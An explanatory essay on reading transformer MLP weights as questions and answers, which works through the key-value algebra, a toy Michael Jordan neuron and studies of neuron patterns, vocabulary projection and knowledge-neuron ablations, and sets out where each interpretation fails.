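# Reading transformer MLP weights as questions and answers, and where the reading fails

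## What an MLP layer computes and why it resembles questions and answers

A transformer, the neural network design behind nearly all large language models, alternates attention layers with multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which many papers call feed-forward layers. MLP layers hold most of a model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and many researchers think they store much of what a model knows about the world. A popular explanation treats an MLP layer as a kind of memory, in which each row of the first weight matrix works as a question about the text so far, such as "is this about Michael Jordan?", and the matching column of the second weight matrix holds the answer, such as "basketball".

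Part of this explanation is algebra that holds for any MLP layer. The rest is a guess about what training puts into the weights. It's easy to mistake the algebra for evidence for the guess, because the formula closely resembles a lookup.

### Tokens, directions and dot products

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. In OpenAI's GPT-3 (*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, 2020), the list has 12,288 numbers. Each position in the text keeps its own vector through the layers, and every layer reads that vector and adds another vector to it. This running total is called the residual stream.

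Attention layers carry information between positions. The output at one position is a weighted average of information from others. MLP layers process each position alone, so an MLP layer can react to "Michael Jordan" at the token "Jordan" only if an earlier attention layer has already copied "Michael" to that position.

A list of 12,288 numbers is also a vector, or arrow, in a space of 12,288 dimensions. Interpretability researchers generally assume that properties of the text, which they call features, correspond to directions in that space. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) cites a result about word vectors as part of the case for this. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen", as if gender had its own direction. The paper also concedes that "feature" is hard to define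 satisfactorily.

The dot product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries. When one vector is a direction of length one, the dot product measures how much of that direction the other vector contains. If the direction stands for "first name Michael", its dot product with the residual stream is large when the stream contains a lot of "Michael", zero when it contains none, and negative when the stream points the other way.

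### The layer as a sum over neurons

An MLP layer works in three steps. The up-projection multiplies the incoming vector x by a matrix with one row per neuron and adds a fixed number, the bias, for each neuron. A nonlinear function f then acts on each of the resulting numbers separately. The simplest choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others alone. Finally the down-projection multiplies the list of activations by a second matrix, with one column per neuron, and the layer adds the result to the residual stream. (Most models first rescale the residual vector to a standard size, so x here means the rescaled vector.)

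Write kᵢ for row i of the up-projection, bᵢ for its bias and vᵢ for column i of the down-projection. Then the layer's output is

y = Σᵢ f(kᵢ · x + bᵢ) vᵢ

plus, in many models, a constant vector that doesn't depend on the input and that most papers drop.

This formula follows from the three steps by the definition of matrix multiplication. Entry i of the up-projection's result is the dot product of row i with x. Because f acts on one entry at a time, neuron i's activation depends on its own row and bias and on no other neuron. Multiplying a matrix by a list of numbers means multiplying each column by the corresponding number and adding the results. The equation is exactly true even if both matrices are filled with random numbers, in which case thousands of meaningless "questions" each trigger a meaningless "answer".

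So the formula can't be evidence that a model stores facts this way, but it does supply the vocabulary. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, call kᵢ a key and vᵢ a value, after the entries of a lookup table, and these names are still used. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) opens its technical background with the same sum, describing the key as a learned pattern and the value as the information that the neuron adds to the residual stream. Those descriptions go beyond the algebra, in which the key and value are only a row and a column of weights.

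The key-value form proves little on its own, because almost any weight matrix can be written as a key-value memory if the keys and values are chosen to suit. In *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited*, Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2022) consider a single weight matrix with no nonlinearity. Each step of training by gradient descent adds to the matrix a product of two vectors, the input the layer saw and the error signal it got back. Apart from its random starting values, the finished matrix is the sum of these products, which is exactly a memory with one entry per training example, whose key is the training input and whose value is the error signal. In their experiment on handwritten digits, 3,000 updates with 128 images each gave every layer 384,000 entries, though each hidden layer had only 800 neurons. They also point out that the decomposition isn't unique, since other ways of splitting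 up the same matrix give a more compact memory.

### The resemblance to memory networks

The comparison with question answering has a literal ancestor. Sukhbaatar, Szlam and colleagues (2015), in *End-To-End Memory Networks*, built a network that read short stories and answered questions about them. In one story Sam walks into the kitchen, picks up an apple, walks into the bedroom and drops the apple; the question is where the apple is. The network turned each sentence i of the story into a memory vector mᵢ, used for matching, and an output vector cᵢ, used for the reply. It turned the question into a vector u and then computed

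pᵢ = softmax(u · mᵢ), o = Σᵢ pᵢ cᵢ

where softmax exponentiates every score and divides by the total, so that the weights pᵢ are positive and add up to one. The output o, combined with the question vector, then went through a last matrix to pick the answer.

In the two formulas, the residual vector x corresponds to the question, the keys to the memory vectors, and the values to the output vectors. The 2015 network computed its memory and output vectors from each story, whereas an MLP layer's keys and values are weights that stay the same for every text. A memory network also normalises its coefficients with a softmax, which an MLP layer does not do. Geva and colleagues, who leave out the biases, describe this as the only formal difference.

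Without the softmax, the layer behaves quite differently. Suppose two memories match the input with scores of 3 and 0. A softmax gives them weights of about 0.95 and 0.05. If the second score rises to 3, each memory gets a weight of 0.5, so the first memory's weight nearly halves even though its score hasn't changed. With ReLU, the weights go from 3 and 0 to 3 and 3. Softmax weights must also add up to one even if every memory matches badly, whereas a ReLU layer can give every memory a weight of zero or give a thousand memories large weights at once.

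Each neuron's coefficient doesn't depend on the other neurons, which helps the question-and-answer picture because one can study each neuron separately. But this independence also complicates the picture, because the layer doesn't select the best match. It adds together what all the neurons write, and the sum may not resemble any single neuron's contribution.

Some researchers have used the resemblance to design models rather than interpret them. In *Augmenting Self-attention with Persistent Memory*, Sukhbaatar, Grave and colleagues (2019) noted that replacing ReLU with softmax and deleting the biases turns an MLP layer into an attention layer over a fixed set of keys and values. (Irie and colleagues trace this observation to Vaswani and colleagues, who introduced the transformer.) They then removed the MLP layers and gave the attention layers extra key-value pairs that don't depend on the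 text. On enwik8, a test of predicting Wikipedia text character by character, their 114-million-parameter model scored 0.98 bits per character, level with a 209-million-parameter transformer that kept its MLP layers. Removing the extra pairs made the model clearly worse. However, an otherwise ordinary transformer with softmax in place of ReLU did less well than the merged design, so ReLU and softmax aren't interchangeable in practice.

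This shows that a memory-style component can do an MLP layer's job, but not that ordinary MLP layers do it the same way. Geva and colleagues similarly object that the experiment reveals little about what MLP layers in a standard transformer contain.

### The Michael Jordan neuron

Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics lessons, shows how one neuron can store one fact in an example written up in *How might LLMs store facts* (Sanderson and Sun, 2024). Sanderson and Sun assume that three nearly perpendicular directions stand for the first name Michael (M), the last name Jordan (J) and basketball (B), and that an attention layer has already combined both names in the vector at the token "Jordan". That vector then has a dot product of 1 with each of M and J.

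Suppose one row of the up-projection equals M + J. Its dot product with x is M·x + J·x, which is 2 for Michael Jordan. Michael Phelps gets 1 for his first name, and Alexis Jordan gets 1 for her last. A bias of −1 lowers these totals to 1, 0 and 0, and ReLU sets any negative total to zero. If the matching column of the down-projection equals B, the layer adds "basketball" to the vector for Michael Jordan and adds nothing for the other two. The column could instead equal B plus directions for the Chicago Bulls and the number 23, so even in this simple example the "answer" may combine several things.

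Sanderson and Sun say they are ignoring what a dot product above 1 would mean. That is reasonable in an introductory lesson, but the neuron gives wrong answers when the dot product is that high. The table applies the same arithmetic to a few more inputs.

| Input | M·x | J·x | Total after bias | Activation | Layer adds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Michael Jordan | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | basketball |
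| Michael Phelps | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | nothing |
| Alexis Jordan | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | nothing |
| Neither name | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | nothing |
| "Michael" alone, at double strength | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | basketball (false positive) |
| Michael Jordan, at half strength | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | nothing (missed) |

The neuron adds two numbers, one for "Michael" and one for "Jordan", and compares the total with a threshold. On the first four rows, it behaves like the AND gate the lesson compares it to, which outputs "yes" only if both of its inputs are "yes". But the neuron doesn't test each name separately, so two units of "Michael" and no "Jordan" give the same total as one unit of each.

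Suppose each name contributes between s and S to the neuron's input when present, and zero when absent. The neuron needs a threshold of at least S to stay inactive when only one name is present, and below 2s to fire on every full name. Both are possible only if S is less than 2s, which means the strongest "Michael" input must be less than twice as strong as the weakest. With three conditions, the strongest must be less than 1.5 times the weakest, and with ten, less than about 1.11 times. A ReLU neuron can therefore be a good conjunctive detector (a unit that responds strongly only when several conditions hold together) for two features of steady strength, but it will be a bad one for ten features unless their strengths hardly vary.

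The rescaling step before the MLP layer fixes the overall size of the vector but not how that size divides among the directions, so the strength of each direction can still vary. For example, a vector with little in it besides "Michael" could end up with a lot of "Michael" after rescaling.

A second neuron with key M, bias −1 and value −B can repair the error. On ordinary Michael Jordan its total is 1 − 1 = 0, so it adds nothing. On a double-strength lone "Michael" its activation is 1, so it adds −B ("minus basketball"), which exactly cancels the false positive. The layer's output is now correct in this case, but the original neuron's is still wrong, so anyone who looked only at that neuron would wrongly conclude that the model confuses people called Michael with a basketball player.

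The choice of f also matters a little. Many models use GELU, a smoothed version of ReLU that turns −1 into about −0.16 rather than 0. With GELU, the neuron would push the output slightly away from basketball on text that mentions neither name. Many recent models use gated neurons, which multiply two separate readings of the input, and the threshold argument above needs redoing for them.

Sanderson and Sun's example shows that an MLP layer could store a fact in one neuron, but they do not present it as a finding about real models. They say that rows do act as directions that the layer compares with its input, and that columns are what it adds when a neuron is active. They also warn that single neurons very rarely represent one clean feature like Michael Jordan, probably because models store more features than they have neurons, which researchers call superposition.

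### How much of the model this covers

GPT-3's residual stream has 12,288 dimensions, and each MLP layer has four times as many neurons, or 49,152. The up-projection has 49,152 × 12,288 weights, about 604 million, and the down-projection has the same number. Sanderson and Sun calculate that the MLP weights in all 96 layers add up to about 116 billion of the model's 175 billion parameters. These layers contain about 4.7 million neurons, each with 12,288 weights for reading from the residual stream and 12,288 for writing to it.

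The two-thirds share follows from the standard proportions. If the residual stream has d dimensions, attention takes about 4d² weights per layer and an MLP layer of four times the width takes 8d². The MLP share can be much larger in newer designs. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), MLP weights make up 114.71 billion of the larger model's 116.83 billion parameters, or 98%. In this mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains 128 separate MLPs and a small router picks four of them for each token, so only about 5.1 billion parameters are used per token. The router also weights the four outputs with a softmax, which restores a little of the memory network's normalisation, but across whole MLPs rather than single neurons.

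Figures like these are a good reason to study MLP layers. They don't say what the weights are for.

### Why single neurons are a sensible place to look

We can write a matrix as keys and values in many different ways, and the nonlinearity is the reason to prefer the version with one entry per neuron.

In a vector space without a privileged basis, there is no reason to expect individual coordinates to mean anything. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with word vectors. If we multiply all the vectors by an invertible matrix and multiply the weights that read them by its inverse, the model's predictions stay exactly the same, but every coordinate now means something different. If "gender" happened to lie along coordinate 7 before the change, it no longer does. The same argument applies to the residual stream if we set aside the rescaling steps.

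Mixing neurons together, for example by rotating the axes, generally changes what an MLP layer computes, because the function f acts on each neuron's total separately. If two neurons have totals of 1 and −1 before the ReLU, ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If the axes are first rotated by 45 degrees, the same point has coordinates (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). With ReLU, one can still shuffle the neurons, or double a neuron's key and bias while halving its value, without changing the output.

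Elhage and colleagues call such axes a privileged basis. Because f acts on each neuron separately, training somewhat favors features that line up with neurons. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) concludes that single neurons are more likely than arbitrary directions to mean something on their own.

A privileged basis makes features likelier to line up with neurons, but Elhage and colleagues stress that it doesn't guarantee this. It does make it meaningful to ask whether they line up. For the same reason, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) uses "neuron" only for values that come straight out of an elementwise nonlinearity.

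The contrast with the residual stream is less clean than the theory suggests. *Privileged bases in the transformer residual stream*, from Anthropic, reports that individual coordinates of the stream are special in practice. It tentatively attributes this to Adam, the standard training algorithm, which adjusts its step size separately for each coordinate, and it rules out the rescaling layers and rounding errors as causes. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) finds that similar response patterns recur along single coordinates in independently trained models. It gives a possible but untested explanation, that a coordinate gets most of its input from a few MLP neurons and so responds to the same things they do. A coordinate can be special without having a single meaning, and the paper notes that this is true of MLP neurons too.

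### Separating the claims

The question-and-answer picture bundles together several claims that can be true or false independently:

- The layer's output is exactly a sum of one contribution per neuron.
- Each key responds to one nameable pattern in the input.
- Each value writes one nameable output, and that output is the right answer to its key's pattern.
- Removing one neuron costs the model one fact and leaves the others intact.

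The exact sum needs no experiment, but the other three are claims about trained weights. Together, these three make up the neuron-level reading, in which each neuron pairs one nameable input pattern with one nameable output. The layer-level reading is the weaker claim that an MLP layer as a whole maps certain inputs to associated outputs, whatever its individual neurons do.

An MLP layer can give the right answers even when its neurons don't each hold a question and its answer. Suppose a layer has two neurons. One fires at strength 1 for any athlete and writes "basketball". The other fires at strength 1 only for Michael Phelps and writes "swimming minus basketball". The layer outputs "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "swimming" for Phelps, because the basketball terms cancel. Both answers are right and both keys are easy to name, but the athlete neuron's value is the wrong answer for Phelps,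 and the Phelps neuron's value isn't a sport. Removing one neuron at a time wouldn't reveal this. Without the Phelps neuron, the layer writes "basketball" for Phelps and still gets Jordan right. Without the athlete neuron, it writes nothing for Jordan, but for Phelps it still writes "swimming minus basketball", which favours swimming. Each removal loses exactly one of the two facts, as if each neuron held one fact.

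Removing a neuron can also mislead in the other direction. If we replace the Michael Jordan neuron with ten copies, each with the same key and bias and with the original column scaled to a tenth, the layer computes exactly the same function, and every copy has a clean question and answer. But deleting one copy removes only a tenth of the signal, so the model may well still predict "basketball". An experimenter who saw no change might wrongly conclude that the deleted neuron had nothing to do with Jordan.

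Not all researchers commit to the strict version. Geva and colleagues conjecture that each key captures "a particular pattern (or set of patterns)", and that its value represents a distribution over the tokens likely to come next. The words in parentheses allow for a neuron with several unrelated triggers, and a distribution over tokens is less definite than an answer. Neurons would still be useful if the strict version failed. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) assume that concepts need not line up with neurons, but still find that about a hundred MLP neurons, a tiny fraction of the model but far more than one, are enough to control its behaviour on a test of subject-verb agreement.

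## The 2021 study of what single neurons respond to and write

Geva and colleagues ran the first direct test of the neuron-level reading in their paper on key-value memories, which they posted in 2020 and presented at a conference in 2021. They checked both halves of their conjecture about keys and values in a trained model. Later papers often cite this one for the question-and-answer picture. The paper has fairly good evidence about the questions but much weaker evidence about the answers, and one of its experiments shows that a layer's answer usually doesn't match any single neuron's.

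The model was small even for 2021, with 16 layers and 247 million parameters. It was trained on WikiText-103, a collection of over 100 million tokens from Wikipedia. Each MLP layer has 4,096 ReLU neurons, for a total of 65,536.

### What the keys respond to

The researchers sampled ten neurons from each layer, 160 in total. For each neuron, they computed its activation on every prefix of every sentence in the training data. (A three-word sentence has three prefixes: the first word, the first two, and the whole sentence.) They then gave the 25 prefixes with the highest activations to graduate students in language processing, who looked for patterns that occurred in at least three of the 25. The students labelled each pattern "shallow", such as a shared last word, or "semantic", such as a shared topic.

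They found at least one pattern for every key, with an average of 3.6 per key, and between 65% and 80% of the prefixes fitted at least one pattern. A neuron in layer 1 responded to text ending in "substitutes". One in layer 6 responded to military text ending in "base" or "bases", and one in layer 16 responded to text about television shows, even when the passages shared no particular word. Shallow patterns dominated in layers 1 to 9, and semantic patterns dominated in the layers above. A second experiment on 1,600 neurons supported this. Deleting the last token of a prefix changed the activation more than deleting the first, but deleting the last token had less effect in the upper layers.

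An average of 3.6 patterns per neuron fits poorly with the claim that each neuron corresponds to one nameable question, although some of the patterns overlap. The paper's appendix prints all 25 prefixes for a neuron in layer 5. In 21 of them the last word is "press", but it's a verb in "players to press", a noun in "post-match press" and a wrestling move in "Gorilla press". So the neuron mostly detects the token, regardless of its meaning. Another prefix ends in "news", and the remaining three fitted no pattern. Two of those three end in "switched", but the rules required a pattern to appear in at least three prefixes. The neuron may well have a second, unrelated trigger that the rules excluded.

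The annotator also marked four of these prefixes as related to the press or news, but not the one about the post-match press. Only one person labelled each key, so we can't tell how often two annotators would have agreed.

### What the top 25 examples leave out

The choice of examples is a bigger problem. Geva and colleagues also found that a typical text activates between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons. The average neuron must therefore be active on 10% to 50% of texts. In this training set, that is at least ten million prefixes, of which the annotators saw 25.

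Each weak activation matters less, but there are far more of them. Suppose a neuron activates at strength 10 on "press", which makes up one token in 10,000, and at strength 1 on "the", which makes up one in 20. In 20,000 tokens, "press" occurs twice and contributes 20 units of activation, while "the" occurs 1,000 times and contributes 1,000. About 98% of what this neuron writes would come from its activations on "the", yet its top 25 examples would all end in "press".

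Patterns in top examples are also surprisingly easy to find. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied an older Google model that turns whole sentences into vectors. Their "neurons" are coordinates of the final layer's vector, not MLP neurons, but they interpreted them the same way, by reading the top examples. For coordinate 221, the top sentences from the website Quora were questions about what songs mean. The top sentences from Wikipedia described dated historical events, and those from novels described characters pulling things out of pockets and briefcases. Across four datasets, the average coordinate had 2.5 distinct patterns.

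They also tried random directions. Two annotators agreed that there was a pattern in 80% of the sets of top sentences for coordinates, 82% of those for random directions, and only 14% of the sets of random sentences. Geva and colleagues required three matching prefixes because three matches would be unlikely among sentences drawn at random. That requirement doesn't rule out finding a pattern in the top sentences for a random direction. If the vectors that MLP layers read behave like BERT's, a key made of random numbers might have passed the test too.

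Automated explanations have the same problem. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) audited a project in which GPT-4 had written explanations for 300,000 neurons of GPT-2 XL. That project scored each explanation on ten texts, five of which contained the neuron's top activations. Huang and colleagues took 300 explanations that had scored at least 0.8 out of 1 and tested them on new sentences. On average, a neuron activated on only 64% of the strings that fitted its explanation, and only half of the strings that activated it fitted the explanation. A neuron supposedly for days of the week responded to "Wednesday" but not "Thursday", and also responded to a sentence about Philadelphia. The researchers also found little or no evidence that the neurons had a causal effect on how the model used the concepts in their explanations.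 *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a 2025 survey, says more generally that top examples give correlational, not causal, explanations of a neuron's activation.

Many neurons do activate most strongly on text that fits a pattern people can describe, as the 2021 study found. But the study didn't establish what those neurons do when they activate less strongly. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) reports that a single neuron's activation tends to fall in different ranges for different concepts.

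### Turning a value into a list of words

A value in this model is a list of 1,024 numbers, which doesn't look like an answer to anything. To read it, Geva and colleagues borrowed the model's own last step. Every token w in the vocabulary has an output vector e_w. To predict the next token, the model takes the dot product of each output vector with the final residual stream and passes these scores through a softmax. The residual stream is a sum, so a neuron with activation m and value v changes the score of token w by

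m (e_w · v)

as long as nothing later in the model interferes. Sorting the vocabulary by e_w · v therefore gives a list with the words that the neuron promotes at the top and those it suppresses at the bottom. If e_w · v is 0.5 for "basketball" and 0 for "tennis", an activation of 2 adds 1 to the score of "basketball" and multiplies its odds against "tennis" by e, about 2.7. The activation affects the size of the push but not the order of the list, because ReLU activations are never negative.

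This method, called vocabulary projection, assumes that a direction means the same thing in layer 3 as it does at the model's output. Geva and colleagues themselves call this assumption naive. Intermediate layers may represent information in a different form that later layers convert, in which case the list of words would be meaningless even if the value was useful to the model.

They then compared the top word on each neuron's value list with the word that actually followed the neuron's single strongest prefix. In layers 1 to 10 the two almost never matched. Agreement rose from layer 11, reaching 3.5%. A random guess from the vocabulary of about 270,000 tokens would be right 0.0004% of the time, so agreement in the upper layers was thousands of times higher than chance.

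Even so, at least 96% of the neurons in the best layer failed the test. The comparison with chance also makes the agreement look stronger than it is. "The" makes up roughly one in twenty words of English text, so a value that always favoured "the" would easily beat a random guess, whatever its key detected. A more informative test would have paired each key with the value of another neuron in the same layer and measured how far the agreement fell.

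However, the test was harsh because it required an exact match. A neuron for sports that ranked "tennis" just above "basketball" would fail on a text about basketball. The correct word tended to move up the list in higher layers, which suggests some of the failures were near misses.

The researchers also picked out the 100 values that put the most probability on a single word, 97 of which were in layers 11 to 16. For 46 of the 100, at least one of the key's top 50 prefixes continued with the predicted word; for the other 54, none did. The match rate varied widely among the 46. One neuron in layer 15 has "part" as its top word, and 92% of its top 50 prefixes continue with it, as in "owing in large part". Another has "jail" as its top word, and only two of its top 50 prefixes (4%) continue with it.

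If most neurons each held one entry in a memory of questions and answers, I would expect better results than these. Still, the experiment shows that some neurons in the upper layers fit this description closely.

### Adding up hundreds of answers

The researchers then studied how the neurons' answers combine. On 4,000 prefixes that the model hadn't seen in training, 10% to 50% of each layer's 4,096 neurons were active, or about 400 to 2,000 neurons. The researchers projected each layer's total output onto the vocabulary and compared its top word with the top word of every neuron in the layer. In every layer, the layer's top word matched none of the neurons' top words in at least 68% of cases.

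This can happen because a word that is second on several neurons' lists can have the highest total score. Suppose one neuron adds 3 to the score of "baseball" and 2 to "basketball", while another adds 3 to "Chicago" and 2 to "basketball". "Basketball" then totals 4, and the other two words total 3 each.

Each neuron could still have a clear question and a clear answer of its own, but usually no single neuron in the layer contains the model's answer. The result fits the layer-level reading much better than the neuron-level one.

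The remaining cases don't prove that one neuron decided the outcome either, because some matches could be accidental when there are 4,096 candidates. In 60% of these cases the word to be predicted was a very common one, such as "the" or "of", and in 43% the prefix had fewer than five tokens. Geva and colleagues suggest that single neurons may "cache" very common patterns, which is very different from storing a fact such as Michael Jordan's sport.

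When the layer adds its output to the residual stream, the word that the stream already ranked highest usually stays on top. When the top word does change, it rarely becomes the MLP layer's own top word, and more often becomes a third word that neither ranked first. Geva and colleagues guessed that the layer might be acting as a veto, pushing down the leading candidate so that another could replace it.

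### Values that promote concepts

In a follow-up, *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) reported results that mostly contradicted the veto idea. They also used an easier test for values. Annotators read the top 30 words on each value's list and looked for a theme shared by at least four of the words, rather than checking whether the top word was the right next word. One value in GPT-2 had "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda" and "sushi" on its list.

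In the WikiText model, 55.1% of the top words belonged to some theme, compared with 22.7% for random vectors with a similar spread of numbers. In GPT-2, the figures were 37% and 16%. The 2021 study of keys lacked this kind of control. The themes appeared in all layers, including those where next-word agreement had been close to zero. However, the test didn't involve the keys, so it doesn't show that a value's theme is a sensible answer to whatever activates the neuron.

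The outputs of whole layers were harder to read than single values. Only 19.7% of the outputs' top words in the WikiText model and 11.8% in GPT-2 belonged to a theme, not counting themes made up of stop words or punctuation. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues take this as a reason to study values one at a time. But the rest of the model receives their sum, so the readable lists don't quite describe what the layer passes on.

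To test the veto idea, the researchers examined the ten largest contributions in each layer. A few neurons strongly promoted the words that rose to the top of the prediction. Words that lost the top place got scores that averaged about zero, which means other words overtook them without the layer specifically suppressing them. In the last few layers, however, some scores for the leading word were strongly negative.

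The paper also has some causal evidence. The researchers hand-picked ten GPT-2 values whose lists contained words like "safe" and "thank", and fixed their activations at a high level. On 1,225 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the share of toxic completions fell from 58.5% to 30.8%, though the model became somewhat worse at predicting text in general. When an automatic toxicity grader was used to pick the ten values, the share fell only to 52.7%. A neuron's word list can therefore be evidence of what the neuron does when forced on, but the neuron may behave differently at its ordinary strength.

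Vocabulary projection has since become a standard tool, and researchers know more about where it works. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) compared feature descriptions based on top examples with descriptions based on projection. Top examples were generally better for predicting which texts activate a feature, projection was better for predicting the effect of amplifying it, and combining them worked best overall. Projection was less reliable in early layers, and it can't easily describe things that no word expresses, such as a position in the text.

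The two descriptions often differ because they describe different things. One feature in that study responds to competitive business text and promotes "war", as in "trade war" or "bidding war". When the researchers compared 100 pairs of descriptions by hand, 41% were similar and 13% had no clear relation. (These were features from sparse autoencoders, separately trained networks that rewrite a model's activations as a few active features, so the percentages may not carry over to neurons.)

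Geva's group has now moved away from giving each neuron a single description. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, start from the view that most neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated features. Their method splits a neuron's weight vector into several directions, each of which projects strongly onto a small set of words. They used these directions to describe neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and another language model compared the results with descriptions based on top examples. On texts ranked between 100th and 500th by activation, the new descriptions won 63% to 69% of comparisons with the strongest method based on top examples. The advantage was largest in this middle range, as one would expect if top examples hide a neuron's weaker responses. However, *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as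 Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found single neurons almost as interpretable as learned features.

### Neurons that remove the word they detect

Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, avoided the problem with top examples by recording only whether each neuron was on or off, not how strongly it activated. They studied Meta's OPT models, which use ReLU and range from 125 million to 66 billion parameters, on more than five million tokens. They counted a neuron as a token detector if it switched on at least 95% of the time for a handful of tokens and those tokens accounted for at least 95% of the times it was on.

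The largest model had 5,351 such neurons. Most of them detect variants of one word, such as "school", "School" and "schools". Their keys are very close to a single nameable question, and the evidence covers weak activations as well as strong ones. They are rare, since a single layer of that model has more than 35,000 neurons. In some of its early layers, over 70% of the neurons never switched on in a larger sample of 20 million tokens, so they may respond to something very rare or to nothing.

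Earlier work had mostly read the top of each value's list, but Voita and colleagues also read the bottom. They found, surprisingly, that more than 80% of the token detectors suppress the token that triggers them. The "school" detector, for example, promotes plausible next words such as "district" but suppresses "school" itself.

This makes some sense, because the residual stream starts out representing the current word and has to end up representing a prediction of the next one, so the current word has to be removed at some point. But it's a strange answer to find in a memory. The question is whether the current word is "school", and the neuron's output in effect makes "district" more likely as the next word and reduces the representation of "school".

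Voita and colleagues also found neurons that respond to a token's position and depend little or not at all on the words. In the second layer of the smallest model, ten of these neurons each respond to certain ranges of positions and together cover the whole text. Each neuron's question is easy to state ("Is this token in one of these ranges?"), but the values don't seem to give meaningful lists of words. Voita and colleagues conclude that the key-value account is true of some neurons but not of the layer in general. Strictly speaking, this is evidence against Geva and colleagues' version of the account, in which values represent words, since a later layer could still use a signal about position.

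Later work has found suppression in other models, but not always in the same place. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) reports that neurons promoting a specific set of words become more common after the model's midpoint, and that neurons suppressing a specific set increase sharply at the very end. In *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025), Gerstner and Schütze compared the reading and writing weights of neurons in 12 newer models. Neurons in the early-middle layers tend to reinforce what they read, while neurons that remove it are more typical of the last layers. This looks like the reverse of OPT, where the detectors that erase their own trigger are in the first half of the network. However, the two studies measured different things, and Gerstner and Schütze caution that Voita's detectors may not count as removal neurons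 under their weight-based definition.

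## Switching off and editing the neurons thought to hold a fact

A neuron can respond to a clear pattern and have a readable word list without affecting the model's answers. To test for an effect, researchers change the neuron's activation or weights and see how the output responds. Two projects from 2021 and 2022 used this approach on facts such as the capital of Ireland. In the first, researchers identified about four neurons per fact and switched them off, while in the second they rewrote facts by changing a whole weight matrix. People cite both projects as support for the question-and-answer picture, but only the first is about single neurons.

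### What ablation can and can't show

Ablation means fixing a component's activation at a constant, usually zero or its average, and checking what the model then gets wrong. If a model stops answering "Dublin" when a neuron is ablated, the neuron was necessary for that answer on that prompt. But the neuron might only signal that the next word should be a city, in which case the model would also do worse on prompts answered by "Paris" or "Oslo". It might also contribute to several unrelated tasks, and ablating it would make the model worse at all of them. An ablation is therefore weak evidence that a neuron holds a particular fact unless the experimenter also tests other facts.

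An ablation that does nothing is just as hard to interpret, because other copies of the neuron may still produce the same effect, as with the ten copies of the Michael Jordan neuron. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) gives a real example, in a model with a specially designed MLP layer. Switching off one unit that distinguished function words from content words barely changed the model's predictions. But removing the same distinction from the layer's whole output did 148 times as much damage as removing a random direction of equal size.

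Other parts of the model can also make up for the damage. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers ablated one attention layer during factual recall, another layer compensated. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same for single attention heads in several model families. The repair was partial, varied a lot between prompts, and sometimes overshot.

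Whether a neuron is set to zero or to its average activation also matters. Suppose its activation is about 5 on ordinary text and 6 on text about Ireland. Setting it to zero removes six units of its value vector, including the five that are present on ordinary text and that later layers depend on. Setting it to its average removes only the one unit specific to Ireland. Setting it to zero could therefore damage the model's answers about Ireland just because it removes the five units that are unrelated to Ireland.

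For this reason, *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) prefers averages, which remove only the information that varies between texts. But in image-recognition networks, *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that setting units to zero did much less damage than setting them to their average. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) instead uses whichever constant harms the model least.

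If a neuron held a single fact, it would be inactive on nearly all text, so its average activation would be close to zero. Setting it to zero or to its average would then have almost the same effect. When the two methods give very different results, the neuron is probably doing something else most of the time.

### Knowledge neurons in BERT

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for neurons that hold individual facts in BERT, an older Google model that can fill in a blank using the text on both sides. The version they used has 12 layers with 3,072 neurons each. They tested 27,738 facts, each in several wordings, such as "The capital of Ireland is ___".

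For each prompt, they scored every neuron's contribution to the right answer. Let P(a) be the probability of that answer when the neuron's activation is a, and let ā be its normal activation. The score is

ā ∫₀¹ P′(tā) dt

They raised each neuron from zero to its normal level in 20 small steps and added up the resulting changes in probability to get its score. They kept neurons that scored more than a fifth of the top score, and then only those that passed for most wordings of the same fact. This second filter was meant to discard neurons that respond to a particular phrasing.

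"Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers" reports an average of 4.13 neurons per fact. The researchers adjusted the second filter until the average fell between two and five, so this number isn't a finding about BERT. The overlap between facts is more informative. Two facts of the same kind, such as two capitals, shared 1.23 of these neurons on average, while facts of different kinds shared 0.09. Some of the neurons therefore probably represent "capital of" rather than any particular capital.

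Setting a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. These are relative changes, so a 60% probability for "Dublin" would fall to about 43%, and "Dublin" would often still be the top answer. Zeroing neurons chosen only for how active they were lowered the right answer's probability by just 1.5%, so a neuron can be very active and contribute little to the answer.

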